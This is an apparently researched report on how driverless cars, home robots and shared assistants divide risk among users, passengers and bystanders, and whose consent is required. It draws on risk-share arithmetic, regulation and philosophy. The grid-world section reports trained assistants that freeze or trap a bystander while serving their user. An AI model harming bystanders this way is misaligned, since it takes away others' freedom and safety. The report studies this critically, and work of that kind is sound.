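# Whose consent counts when an AI system distributes risk among people in the same place

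## What it means for a machine to distribute risk among people nearby

A machine distributes risk when it acts in a way that makes one person safer and another less safe. Driverless cars do this on the street, and robots and shared software assistants do it in homes. Often only one of the people affected chose to have the machine there. Whether the others must agree, and to what, is as much a question for the ethics of risk as for engineering. Medicine has dealt with versions of this question for decades.

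### Three cases

A driverless car is travelling along a two-way street, with a cyclist in a painted bicycle lane on its right and a van coming the other way. The car can take any position in its lane. If it moves slightly left, a collision with the cyclist becomes less likely and a collision with the van more likely. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) discusses a similar situation and points out that the limited space on the road forces this trade-off. Often no position lowers one person's chance of an accident without raising someone else's. Braking involves the same kind of trade-off between the people in front and the people behind.

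Most writing on the ethics of driverless cars borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In this case, nobody crashes or faces such a dilemma. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues that most ethical choices in driving are much smaller, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian. Human drivers make these choices by instinct, but engineers write them into software, perhaps years ahead, and a fleet of cars repeats them until a slight shift in the odds causes actual injuries.

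Goodall takes an example from a Google patent in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a truck on its left and a small car on its right. The software keeps closer to the small car because a crash with it would probably do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers can expect slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars. Goodall objects that this "transfers risk from one party to another, without anyone's consent."

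The arithmetic in such systems can hide the transfer of risk from one person to another. In a second Google patent that Goodall discusses, the software multiplies the badness of each possible event by its probability and adds up the results. In the patent's illustrative numbers, a blow from an oncoming vehicle has a badness of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, which gives a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a badness of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, which gives a penalty of 1. Both penalties go into one total, which doesn't show whether the danger falls on the person in the car or the person in the road. Seeing how the risk is distributed requires calculating each person's *risk share*, which is the probability of each harm to that person times its severity, added up across all the harms.

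*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compares a car that counts only its own risk with one that weighs everybody's, across 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The second car took on 7 to 9 percent more risk, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8 to 22 percent. These risks were computed in a simulation where the other road users did not react to the car, so they are weak evidence about injuries on real streets. Still, the results suggest that somebody's choice, and not just traffic, determines how risk is divided.

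In the second case, the person who chooses the setting is in the car. A woman uses Tesla's driver-assistance system to drive her sister and her sister's small child to the station. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of Tesla's owner's manual lists five speed profiles. "Sloth" stays under the speed limit, while "Mad Max" drives fastest and changes lanes most often. The driver can switch profiles by rolling a button on the steering wheel, and the car keeps her selection for the next trip. They are late, so she picks Mad Max. Her sister may not notice, and the cyclists they pass have no say in the choice.

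Authorities have a clear view of who answers for the result. When the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla about Mad Max, it added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, likewise holds that the driver remains responsible. That settles who pays the fine. It leaves open whether the driver was entitled to choose that much danger for the others, and the danger to people outside can be considerable. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, describes tests of the system by a Belgian road-safety group. In 55 percent of the 30 km/h zones tested, the car averaged 44 km/h. On streets where Belgian law forbids overtaking cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to step in several times. (Elsewhere it often yielded to cyclists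 quite courteously.)

The third case is a household. A grandmother with poor balance lives with her son, his two-year-old and a home robot. She asks the robot for tea. If it brings the tea, she avoids the risk of falling on the way to the kitchen, but the robot has to carry a hot drink through the hall where the child plays. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) worry about similar household accidents, such as a robot putting a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Home robots still fail often enough to make this a practical worry. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), the robot maker Figure reports that its robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks included making beds and folding towels. A badly folded towel is harmless, but a robot that fails at such tasks may also be asked to carry hot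 drinks.

A shared assistant can do something similar without a body. Suppose the son tells the software that controls the locks to leave the back door unlocked until he gets home at midnight. He avoids being locked out, but his mother, asleep upstairs, is slightly more likely to meet a burglar.

### Users, co-users, passengers and bystanders

This report uses four terms for these people. A *user* chose to use the system or gives it instructions, like the woman at the wheel. *Co-users* use the same system at the same time and may want different things from it, like the grandmother and her son. A *passenger* is anyone the system carries, whether or not they control it. A *bystander* is someone who did not choose to use the system but whom it can harm or hinder, like the cyclist, the van driver, or a visitor to the house.

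People move between these roles. A woman cycling to work past a driverless car is a bystander to it. At noon she hails a driverless taxi, which makes her both a user and a passenger. When a colleague drives her home with the speed profile set to "Hurry", she is a passenger who chose the lift but not the speed. In the evening she and her partner are co-users who give their robot conflicting orders. Then she visits a neighbour, whose robot rolls past her feet. Booking the taxi does not give anyone permission to pass close to her bicycle the next morning. She can also accept more danger in the taxi than on the bicycle without contradicting herself, because she benefits from the taxi.

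A cruder division is common in writing on cars. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety*, sort people by whether they are inside the vehicle. This division is useful for tracking commercial pressure. They quote a Mercedes-Benz manager who said in 2016 that if only one death can be prevented, the car should save the person inside, and they observe that the people inside are the likely customers. But the division doesn't track consent, because it groups a child in the back seat with the other occupants even though she has no more chosen to be there than a cyclist has chosen to be near the car.

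Goodall borrows a better distinction from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. The driver who picks Mad Max is all three. Her sister is exposed and benefits, because she may catch her train. The cyclist is only exposed. The engineer who set the lane position in the first case decided for everyone, but is not on the street and so is not exposed.

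### The kinds of consent

*Informed consent* is permission that a person gives freely when she is able to decide, knows what the risk is and can refuse. Each part can fail on its own. If she doesn't know the risk, she has agreed to something other than what happens. If she lacks capacity, meaning the ability to understand the choice and weigh it, her "yes" does not authorize the risk. A two-year-old lacks capacity, and a drunk passenger may lack it temporarily. She is free to refuse only if she can bear the consequences of saying "no" and her refusal changes what happens next.

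A Tesla driver comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Before first use she has to park the car, read a pop-up window and touch "Yes", and she can leave the system off. But she may not know how the car will drive. According to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report, software updates change how each speed profile behaves, sometimes by a lot. Some owners complain that "Standard" is too fast, while others find that "Mad Max" drives below the limit. A driver who accepted "Standard" may therefore be using a rather different profile a few months later.

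Her sister is in a worse position. She can object, but she has seen no pop-up and may not know that a gentler profile exists. The cyclist is capable of deciding, but nobody tells her which profile the approaching vehicle is using, so she can refuse only by staying off the road.

When the full conditions for consent cannot be met, the most familiar substitute is consent by a representative. A parent agrees to a child's car journey, or a daughter with legal authority over her father's care agrees to let a robot lift him out of bed. This works when the person cannot decide and someone else has the standing to decide for him. It does not cover everyone in the car. The sister is an adult the driver could ask, and driving does not make someone her representative.

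*Presumed consent* is a judgement that a person would agree if asked, made when asking is impossible. A surgeon operates on an unconscious crash victim on this basis. If the grandmother lies unconscious in a smoke-filled room, a robot that drags her out may bruise her or break her hip, and it is hard to believe she would mind. But the term is misleading, because she has not given permission. Someone has guessed what she would want, and even a very good guess has to be justified on its own grounds.

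People also ask for consent afterwards. Doctors who enrolled an unconscious patient in a study may ask him, once he wakes, whether he wants to stay in it. What such a request can achieve depends on what can still be changed. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots can observe people, and that the data may be used to train later models, without those people's informed consent. A host can ask a departing visitor whether she minds that the robot filmed her, and delete the film if she does. A cyclist whom a car has just passed at arm's length can forgive the pass or complain about it, but she has already run the risk.

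### Why a preference is not a permission

A preference is a state of mind, whereas consent is an act that changes what others may do to the person who gives it. The two are easy to confuse, especially for engineers, who can measure preferences, but a person can have either without the other. The sister may hate fast driving and still consent to it by saying "go on, then" because the train leaves in ten minutes. The van driver in the first case may be a keen cyclist who would gladly have every car pass closer to his van and further from the bicycle, but he hasn't consented to the extra risk, because nobody has asked him.

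Krügel reports a study in which 1,807 people in Germany used a slider to position a self-driving car between two other road users. On average, they moved it away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. They did so even when they had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. Krügel and Uhl, in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to almost 11,000 participants in eight countries and found strikingly similar preferences.

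The survey is good evidence about what people want from such cars. Krügel argues that citizens should have a say in how traffic risk is divided, since they are the ones in the traffic, and that seems right. But even if all 1,807 participants had agreed on a general rule, the van driver would not have given his permission. The survey can only support a guess about whether he would agree, which is closer to presumed consent than to actual consent.

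### The assumption of a single user

Much of the engineering avoids this problem by assuming that the machine serves one person. Krügel notes that research on driving software calls the car under control the "ego-vehicle" and the other vehicles "obstacles". Some household robotics research makes a similar assumption. *COMMET* (2025) is a system for robots that run into trouble halfway through a task, for instance because another person is occupying the space or tries to give the robot orders. A language model uses five earlier cases from the user to predict how that user would like the conflict resolved. Even an accurate prediction leaves out what the other person wants.

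More recent work does include the others. *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots in situations where human values conflict, requires each scene to list every person the robot's decision materially affects. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday company, includes a case in which one resident has asked for the scissors and another picks up the only pair. The robot has to deal with the conflict "instead of carrying out one side's request". Both are improvements, but a robot can still mediate skilfully between two adults who want the scissors and overlook the toddler who will find them on the sofa.

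Safety regulation does not settle how a car should distribute risk, either. UN News (2026) reports that UN rules require manufacturers to show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and EU regulations are both based on this notion. Such a standard can rule out a dangerous car, but it gives no reason to choose between two cars that meet it if one favours the cyclist and the other favours the van.

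Anyone who builds or judges such a system has to find out who is at risk and how much of the risk falls on each person. They also have to decide whose consent is necessary. It cannot be everyone's for everything, since a strict right against any added risk would forbid driving altogether. Some risk will remain, and dividing it requires a rule, such as the lowest total or the best outcome for the worst-off person. People who share the machine will disagree, and expeditions have long experience of disagreement under shared danger. There have to be limits on what users may choose for one another and for outsiders, and a policy for emergencies that leave no time to ask. The people who live where the machine will run should be heard before it starts. Once it is running, someone has to check whether the risk falls where the designers said it would, and have the power to stop the system if it does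 not.

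## Finding who is put at risk and measuring each person's share

In the bicycle lane and cup of tea cases, the people at risk are easy to name because there are only two or three of them. A fleet of driverless taxis passes thousands of people a day. The designers can't name them all, but they can list the kinds of people the taxis might harm, choose a baseline, estimate how far each group's share of the risk departs from it, and publish each group's share as well as the total. The mathematics is easy, but including everyone and choosing a fair baseline are harder.

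### Who is within reach

The list should start from what the machine can do. A taxi can hit people, so the list includes its passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A taxi can also stop in the wrong place, which adds people it will never touch. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, collect incidents involving robotaxis, many of them in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Some robotaxis stop where they are when the software meets a situation it cannot handle. That makes a crash less likely, but it can hold up a fire engine, so a man in a burning flat six streets away is within the taxi's reach. (Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents harmed anyone.)

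A home robot puts fewer people at risk, but some of them live outside the household. For the tea-carrying robot, the list might include the grandmother, her son, the toddler, the weekly cleaner, a courier at the door, and the neighbour downstairs if the robot can leave a tap running.

Counting only the people who interact with a machine can miss others it puts at risk. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a robot that looked like a delivery robot in public places and staged moments when it got stuck, to see who would help. In the first days, most passers-by walked past without paying it much attention, but people who ignore a robot can still trip over it.

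Each entry on the list should record who benefits from the risk and who decides on it. According to Goodall, Hansson also asks whether the people exposed have the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot be informed or included in the decision. The toddler doesn't have that information, and could not understand it or take part in the decision.

### Calculating a risk share

Engineers already have the ingredients. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In practice, according to Koopman and Widen, the car industry applies this to one hazard at a time and treats a vehicle as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle. A risk share does that sum for one person:

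R(i) = Σ p(i, h) × s(i, h)

Here *i* is the person and *h* runs over all the harms that could happen to her. p(i, h) is the probability that harm *h* happens to her over some stated amount of use, and s(i, h) is how bad it would be for her. A group's share is the sum of its members' shares.

Suppose, in the earlier tea example, that a bruise scores 1, a serious scald 100 and a broken hip 500 (all numbers here are invented). If the grandmother fetches 10,000 cups herself, she can expect 20 falls that bruise her and one that breaks her hip, so her share is 20 × 1 + 1 × 500 = 520. She can also expect to scald the toddler once, which gives him a share of 100. If the robot carries the tea, her share from these trips drops to 0, but the robot scalds the toddler three times and his share rises to 300. The household's total falls from 620 to 300, but the toddler's share triples, even though he doesn't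 drink tea.

The severity scores are judgements, and they can change the result. Someone who thinks that scalding a toddler is as bad as breaking a hip would score the scald at 500, which raises the total from 1,020 to 1,500. With that score, the robot makes the household as a whole worse off. It is therefore best to publish the expected number of each kind of harm next to the weighted sum, so that readers can apply their own scores. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly recommends that comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers cover major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage, as well as deaths.

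### What the total leaves out

Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries per million trips and a company's driverless cars cause 70, but serious injuries among pedestrians rise from 10 to 15. Assume all the injuries are equally severe, so the counts can be used to measure each group's share of the risk.

The company can truthfully advertise a 30 percent fall in serious injuries. Among everyone except pedestrians, injuries fall by 39 percent, from 90 to 55. But pedestrian injuries rise by half, from 10 to 15, and pedestrians go from a tenth of the injured to more than a fifth. Someone who often rides in these cars and seldom walks near them is probably safer overall, but a child who walks to school and never rides in one faces more risk and gets no safety benefit in return.

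Much of the debate about driverless cars focuses on total harm. The usual test is a *positive risk balance*, meaning the cars do less harm overall than human drivers. In 2017, a German ethics commission made this a condition for licensing them. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat it as necessary but not sufficient. They expect the public to reject a system that increases harm to an identifiable group, particularly a vulnerable one, even when total harm falls.

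Someone who judges the cars by total injuries can reasonably reply that keeping them off the road would leave 30 more people seriously injured for every million trips, and that those people matter as much as the five extra pedestrians. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on the risk rule one accepts. But even someone who cares only about the total should want the separate figures, because engineers can use them to find faults. If the five extra injuries come from one fault in how the cars approach crossings, fixing it would bring the total down to 65.

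### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the figures of 100 and 10 are national averages for human drivers. The table compares the driverless cars with that baseline and two other baselines, again using invented numbers for serious injuries per million trips.

| | Everyone | Pedestrians | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driverless cars | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| Average human drivers, whole country | 100 | 10 | 90 |
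| Average human drivers, same city streets | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| Careful, sober human drivers, same streets, equally new cars | 60 | 12 | 48 |

Who the driverless cars harm depends on which human drivers they are compared with, even though the cars' own performance is the same in every comparison. They are safer than the national average for most people but more dangerous for pedestrians, though that average includes motorways, where nobody walks. Compared with human drivers on the same city streets, they reduce pedestrian injuries by a quarter and make everyone else safer too. They are worse for both groups than careful, sober people driving equally modern cars on those streets.

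Real baselines can differ this much. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They also describe an unfair comparison that is easy to make by accident. The makers of a new car with the latest safety equipment compare its record on empty streets in fair weather with that of an average driver, whose car is 12 years old and whose record includes snow, twilight and some drunk driving.

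Differences in equipment are especially likely to hide harm caused by driving software. Suppose every driverless car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not. The braking prevents many crashes, the driving software causes some new ones, and the driverless cars still crash less often overall than the older ones. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the benefit of the braking offsets the harm from the software. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with the feature on than with it off. Measuring the software's effect requires comparing the driverless car with the same car driven by a person.

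Sometimes robotaxis should be compared with public transport, which Koopman and Widen note is far safer than driving. If robotaxis attract people who used to take the bus, those people may be in more danger, even if the robotaxis are as safe as human-driven cars.

The British government has had to choose a baseline for the safety of driverless cars. *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on safety principles, describes three standards offered by the Law Commission: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general. In its draft, the government adopts the competent and careful driver. Where developers compare their cars with human drivers, it asks for data from comparable places and from drivers who are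 sober, attentive and law-abiding. In the example, that suggests using the last row of the table. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

Under the draft, developers should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It gives no figure for what would be disproportionate, so a company could argue that five more injured pedestrians are in proportion to 35 fewer injuries among everyone else. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a group of experts advising the European Commission, sets a stricter condition that such cars should not increase the risk of harm to road users compared with manual driving. Koopman and Widen read this as applying to every category of road user, whatever happens to the total.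 Even this condition depends on the baseline, because 15 injured pedestrians would fail it if the baseline were 10 but pass if it were 20.

No baseline is morally neutral, either. Using today's streets as the baseline treats the danger that pedestrians already face from traffic as their fair share. The European experts instead recommended that driverless cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities of risk. Someone who thinks the old shares were unfair can therefore be dissatisfied with a system that leaves everyone's share unchanged.

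### Risk as the other driver faces it

Before a car has driven a million trips, its designers have to estimate risk shares by simulation. The car's own software also needs an estimate of other people's risk to take it into account. Most planning software calculates risk only from the position of the car it controls. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. If the front of one car hits the door of another, the people behind the door are usually hurt more. The road users may also differ in what they know. A driverless car overtaking through a driver's blind spot may have excellent data on her position, while she doesn't know it is there.

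Their planner is meant to capture both differences. To calculate the car's own risk, it estimates the probabilities of where each nearby road user will be over the next few moments. It then adds up the severity of every possible collision, weighted by its probability. To calculate another driver's risk, it puts her vehicle at its expected position and treats the driverless car's position as uncertain, since she can't be sure what that car will do next.

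The planner has three settings. The "egoistic" one minimizes only the car's own risk, the "altruistic" one only the risk to others, and the "collective" one the sum of the two. In every setting, the planner also tries to keep the car close to its intended route and speed. The simulated scenarios included 547 at a T-junction, 71 with merging traffic and 65 from recordings of a US highway. The researchers ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two, varying how uncertain the other road users were about the car's movements.

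A left turn at the T-junction shows how the car can make itself safer by putting others at more risk. With the egoistic setting, it turned before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, whereas with the altruistic or collective setting it stopped and let the vehicle pass. Over all the T-junction scenarios, the egoistic setting reduced the car's own risk the most but left the others with significantly more risk than the altruistic setting did. The altruistic setting put the car at significant risk without consistently making the others much safer than the collective setting did.

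The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are hardly any models yet of how other drivers predict a driverless car's behaviour. They also simplified how speed affects severity, and expect a better model to show larger differences between road users. The planner leaves out the risks other road users pose to one another. If the car frightens the van driver into swerving towards the cyclist, the planner doesn't count the extra danger to the cyclist.

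The fall of 8 to 22 percent in other people's risk under the collective setting is an average per road user, so it does not show how each person's share changed. Because the collective setting minimizes a sum, and some scenarios contain more than 20 other road users, one cyclist's risk could rise considerably while the average fell.

### Harm that is not injury

A robot can make someone's life worse without touching them. If it parks in the hall whenever the grandmother is likely to need it there, the son may be unable to reach his own front door. ISO 26262 counts only injury or damage to persons as harm, so under that standard his share of risk from the blocked hall would be zero.

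Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, propose a way to measure this sort of loss. They use *effective empowerment*, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect where things end up:

E = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps)

The I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. Suppose a woman is equally likely to step in any of four directions, and each step takes her to a different place. If you know which step she took, you know exactly where she is, so her effective empowerment is 2 bits, enough to tell four outcomes apart. If boxes surround her and she stays put whatever she tries, you learn nothing about where she is by knowing her choice, and her effective empowerment is 0. Calculating effective empowerment does not require knowing what she wants.

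To measure how an assistant affects a bystander, Yang and colleagues add up her effective empowerment over an episode, weighting later steps slightly less. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, which in these experiments acts at random. They then subtract the trained assistant's sum from the reference assistant's. If the result is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered her.

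The experiments take place on a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, score a point on arrival and get a new goal. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and the bystander's interests play no part in its training. One version of the assistant maximizes the user's effective empowerment. The other infers the user's goal and helps her reach it. The researchers gave the assistant four levels of capability and generated 100 random layouts for each level. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

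| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

For the two weaker assistants, the difference between the objectives could easily be chance. For the two stronger ones, the difference is large on the same layouts, so the floor plan cannot fully explain it. More capability did not always make things worse. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell when the assistant could move any box, which gives it more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The power to freeze the bystander for three steps was very harmful when combined with goal inference. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treats her movements as noise that interferes with the user's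 goal, and freezes her to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant has less reason to stop her.

None of the assistants was told to harm the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up occupying the bystander's goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant learned to leave it there because moving it never helped the user.

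The corner case also shows how much the measured harm depends on the reference assistant. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander, so the trained assistant looks harmful by comparison. But it has taken nothing from her relative to a room with no assistant, since she would have been stuck there anyway. One can reasonably object that a robot able to free a trapped person should do so, but that objection is about failing to help her rather than harming her. In the last row of the table, the random baseline probably makes the trained assistant look less harmful than it is, since a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. Comparing each assistant with a room without one as well would separate these cases.

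The percentages also don't predict how often home robots will get in people's way. The program that generated the layouts was designed to put boxes next to the user so that the assistant had something to do. The paper's definition includes any loss, however small, so the rates measure how often bystanders lost out but not how much they lost.

The simulated bystanders are also much simpler than people. They follow a fixed shortest-path algorithm and never adapt to the assistant, while a real bystander might ask the robot to move, shove the box aside, complain to her son or unplug the robot. She might also give up and start avoiding the hall, and the harm would then persist with no visible conflict. Effective empowerment also does not measure how much a place matters to her. In the grid, losing access to a square counts the same whether it represents the bathroom or a broom cupboard.

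For these reasons, lost freedom of action should have its own line next to the risk share. Converting it into injuries would require a severity score that nobody has good grounds for choosing. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This joint version raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user scored fewer points, so someone has to decide whether the user should accept that loss to protect the bystander.

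### People who go missing from the figures

Software can only calculate risk for people it detects. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker in yellow. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the software may not recognize the worker as a person, and its estimate of the risk to people then leaves him out. They also describe a real crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the victim, and the car pulled over, which is normally the cautious thing to do, dragging the pedestrian underneath. An estimate of risk shares that relies on the car's own detections will repeat the car's detection errors, so it needs to be checked against injury records from outside the company.

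The list also leaves out people who have no category of their own. Road workers, police officers and paramedics have to stand in the road for their jobs, often at night and among flashing lights. A US investigation of one driver-assistance system found at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. Children are easy to overlook too, because they are counted as pedestrians. They are shorter than adults and may step out from behind a bus. A vehicle with its automation switched on has hit a child getting off a school bus. Koopman and Widen would also check the figures for older people, people with limited mobility or impaired senses, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing.

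Even a figure for pedestrians is an average, and it can hide an increased risk to a small group. Suppose that road workers account for 1 of the 10 pedestrian injuries under human drivers and 6 of the 15 under the driverless cars. Road workers' injuries have risen sixfold, while all other pedestrians suffer 9 injuries in both cases and are in no more danger than before. To address the increase, the engineers should therefore look at roadworks rather than crossings.

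Some companies break down their results by type of road user. The British consultation quotes figures from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States and reports 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have, and 82 percent fewer that injure cyclists and motorcyclists. This record is much better than the invented company's, and the breakdown is far more useful than a single total, but it doesn't give separate figures for road workers or children.

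Place can matter as much as occupation. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. This may be an unfair burden, or it may reflect the district's volume of emergency calls, which is among the highest in the country. Telling which would require comparing the number of incidents with the number of calls in each district.

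If the groups are too small, their injury numbers become too small to interpret. A rise from 1 injury to 2 in a million trips may be chance. The designers should fix the list of groups before the results come in. Otherwise a critic can search for a group that happened to do badly, and a company can hide a rise in injuries among road workers by counting them with other pedestrians, or with everyone else.

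## Deciding whose consent is required

The simplest answer is that everyone on the list must agree, but a general right to refuse risk would forbid almost everything, which philosophers call the *paralysis problem*. The right seems natural because if nobody may harm a person without her agreement, perhaps nobody may endanger her without it either. Anyone whose share of the risk a machine increases could then refuse. But pedestrians could also forbid someone from driving to the shops, since driving puts them in slight danger, and people in the flat upstairs could forbid a neighbour from cooking, since it might start a fire.

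A right to veto risk also cannot be granted to everyone at once. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, imagines a choice between driving, which slightly endangers a pedestrian, and staying in a flat whose floor might collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour both have a veto and both use it, neither option is permitted. The same problem arises for the car beside the bicycle lane, where the cyclist could veto a move to the right, the van driver could veto a move to the left, and the people behind could veto braking.

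Another response is to deny that a risk by itself wrongs anyone, since most risks never turn into harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that lends some support to this view. Suppose a toxin in the air of a workplace makes about 25 percent of the men who breathe it seriously ill. Perry argues that each man either has the characteristics that make him vulnerable or lacks them, and the 25 percent only reflects ignorance about which men have them. The risk is therefore not itself a harm. Even so, Perry thinks that exposing the men can violate their rights, and that seems correct. An employer who lets the toxin leak has treated the men badly even if none of them is vulnerable.

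So people have some right against risk, but it must have limits.

### Limits on the right

One proposal is to set a threshold below which a risk is too small to violate anyone's rights. Suppose the threshold for passing a cyclist is a 1 in 10 million chance of killing her, and a driverless taxi passes her with a chance of 1 in 20 million. (These numbers are invented, and much too high for a real taxi.) If such taxis pass her 10,000 times a year, her yearly risk of death from them is about 1 in 2,000. A fleet that makes 100 million passes a year would kill five people a year on average, even though each pass is below the threshold. Applying the threshold to her total yearly risk avoids this, but then whether one company's taxi may pass her depends on how many taxis its rivals run. A threshold also permits pointless risks. A car that swerves towards cyclists to amuse its passengers wrongs the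 cyclists even if the chance of a collision is tiny.

A second proposal allows the risk but requires compensation for it. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the taxi company owes the cyclist 10p per pass, or £1,000 a year. The company would have to identify everyone the taxi passes, and the cyclist might prefer another half metre of room to the money. Paying only the people the taxi injures is much easier, and insurers already do it, but this can't compensate people who are killed. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with both proposals and concludes that, without an adequate account of where the threshold lies, the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk.

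Steigleder is more optimistic, because he makes the right depend on reasons. He thinks people have a right not to be exposed to relevant risks without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. To reconcile these rights, he considers general rules. If a general ban on a kind of risk would restrict people's freedom too much, they may impose that risk. If a general permission would damage people's well-being too much, anyone who imposes the risk needs a sufficient reason.

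Careful driving is probably permitted. Testing unfinished software near a school probably needs a special reason, since banning it would delay a company and cost it money but would hardly stop anyone living as they choose. It is harder to decide how much restriction of people's freedom is "too much". A blind man might argue that driverless taxis give him a freedom his neighbours already have, and that delaying the taxis restricts that freedom.

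Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them gets to drive. A cyclist puts up with delivery vans, which bring her shopping. Because the system has to benefit each exposed person, a company cannot justify the risk it imposes by pointing to a fall in total injuries. The child in the earlier example, who walks to school and never takes a taxi, still has a complaint even if the total falls.

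The argument's weak point is that its result depends on what counts as the system. The child loses if the system is only the taxis, but almost everyone gains if it is all of modern transport, including ambulances. Under the broader definition, a company could add nearly any danger and almost everyone would still come out ahead. It seems best to assess the proposed change together with the benefits it brings, because the change is what its proposers have to justify.

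Under contractualism, the last of these answers, an act is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, we compare people's complaints one at a time, so a million small conveniences cannot together outweigh one death. The verdict then depends on how we measure a complaint about risk. If we measure it by what finally happens, whoever a taxi kills has lost far more than any one passenger gained from a cheap ride, and the paralysis problem returns. If we measure it by each person's prospects beforehand, most people face a tiny danger and get something for it, so few of them can reasonably object.

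Judging by prospects is more workable, but it makes the strength of a complaint depend on what people know. If a company publishes only one figure for all pedestrians, the road workers in the earlier example, whose injuries rose sixfold, seem to have only a small complaint. A company should not be able to weaken complaints by keeping poor statistics, so complaints should be judged by the evidence it could reasonably have collected.

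None of these answers gives every bystander a veto. Even when a bystander's permission isn't required, she can still demand a good reason for the risk and a fair return for bearing it. Medical researchers have had to consider when permission is required, because their work depends on consent and some of it endangers people who never consented.

### Bystanders in medical research

In 2016, US researchers were considering a trial that would infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could consent, but the virus could also spread to people who could not, including the volunteers' future sexual partners and anyone bitten by the same mosquitoes. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* (2019) notes that infection during pregnancy can leave a child with an abnormally small head and other severe problems.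 According to Steel, a panel commissioned to study the trial's ethics concluded that the risk to third parties had to be close to zero, because they generally couldn't know about it, protect themselves or consent.

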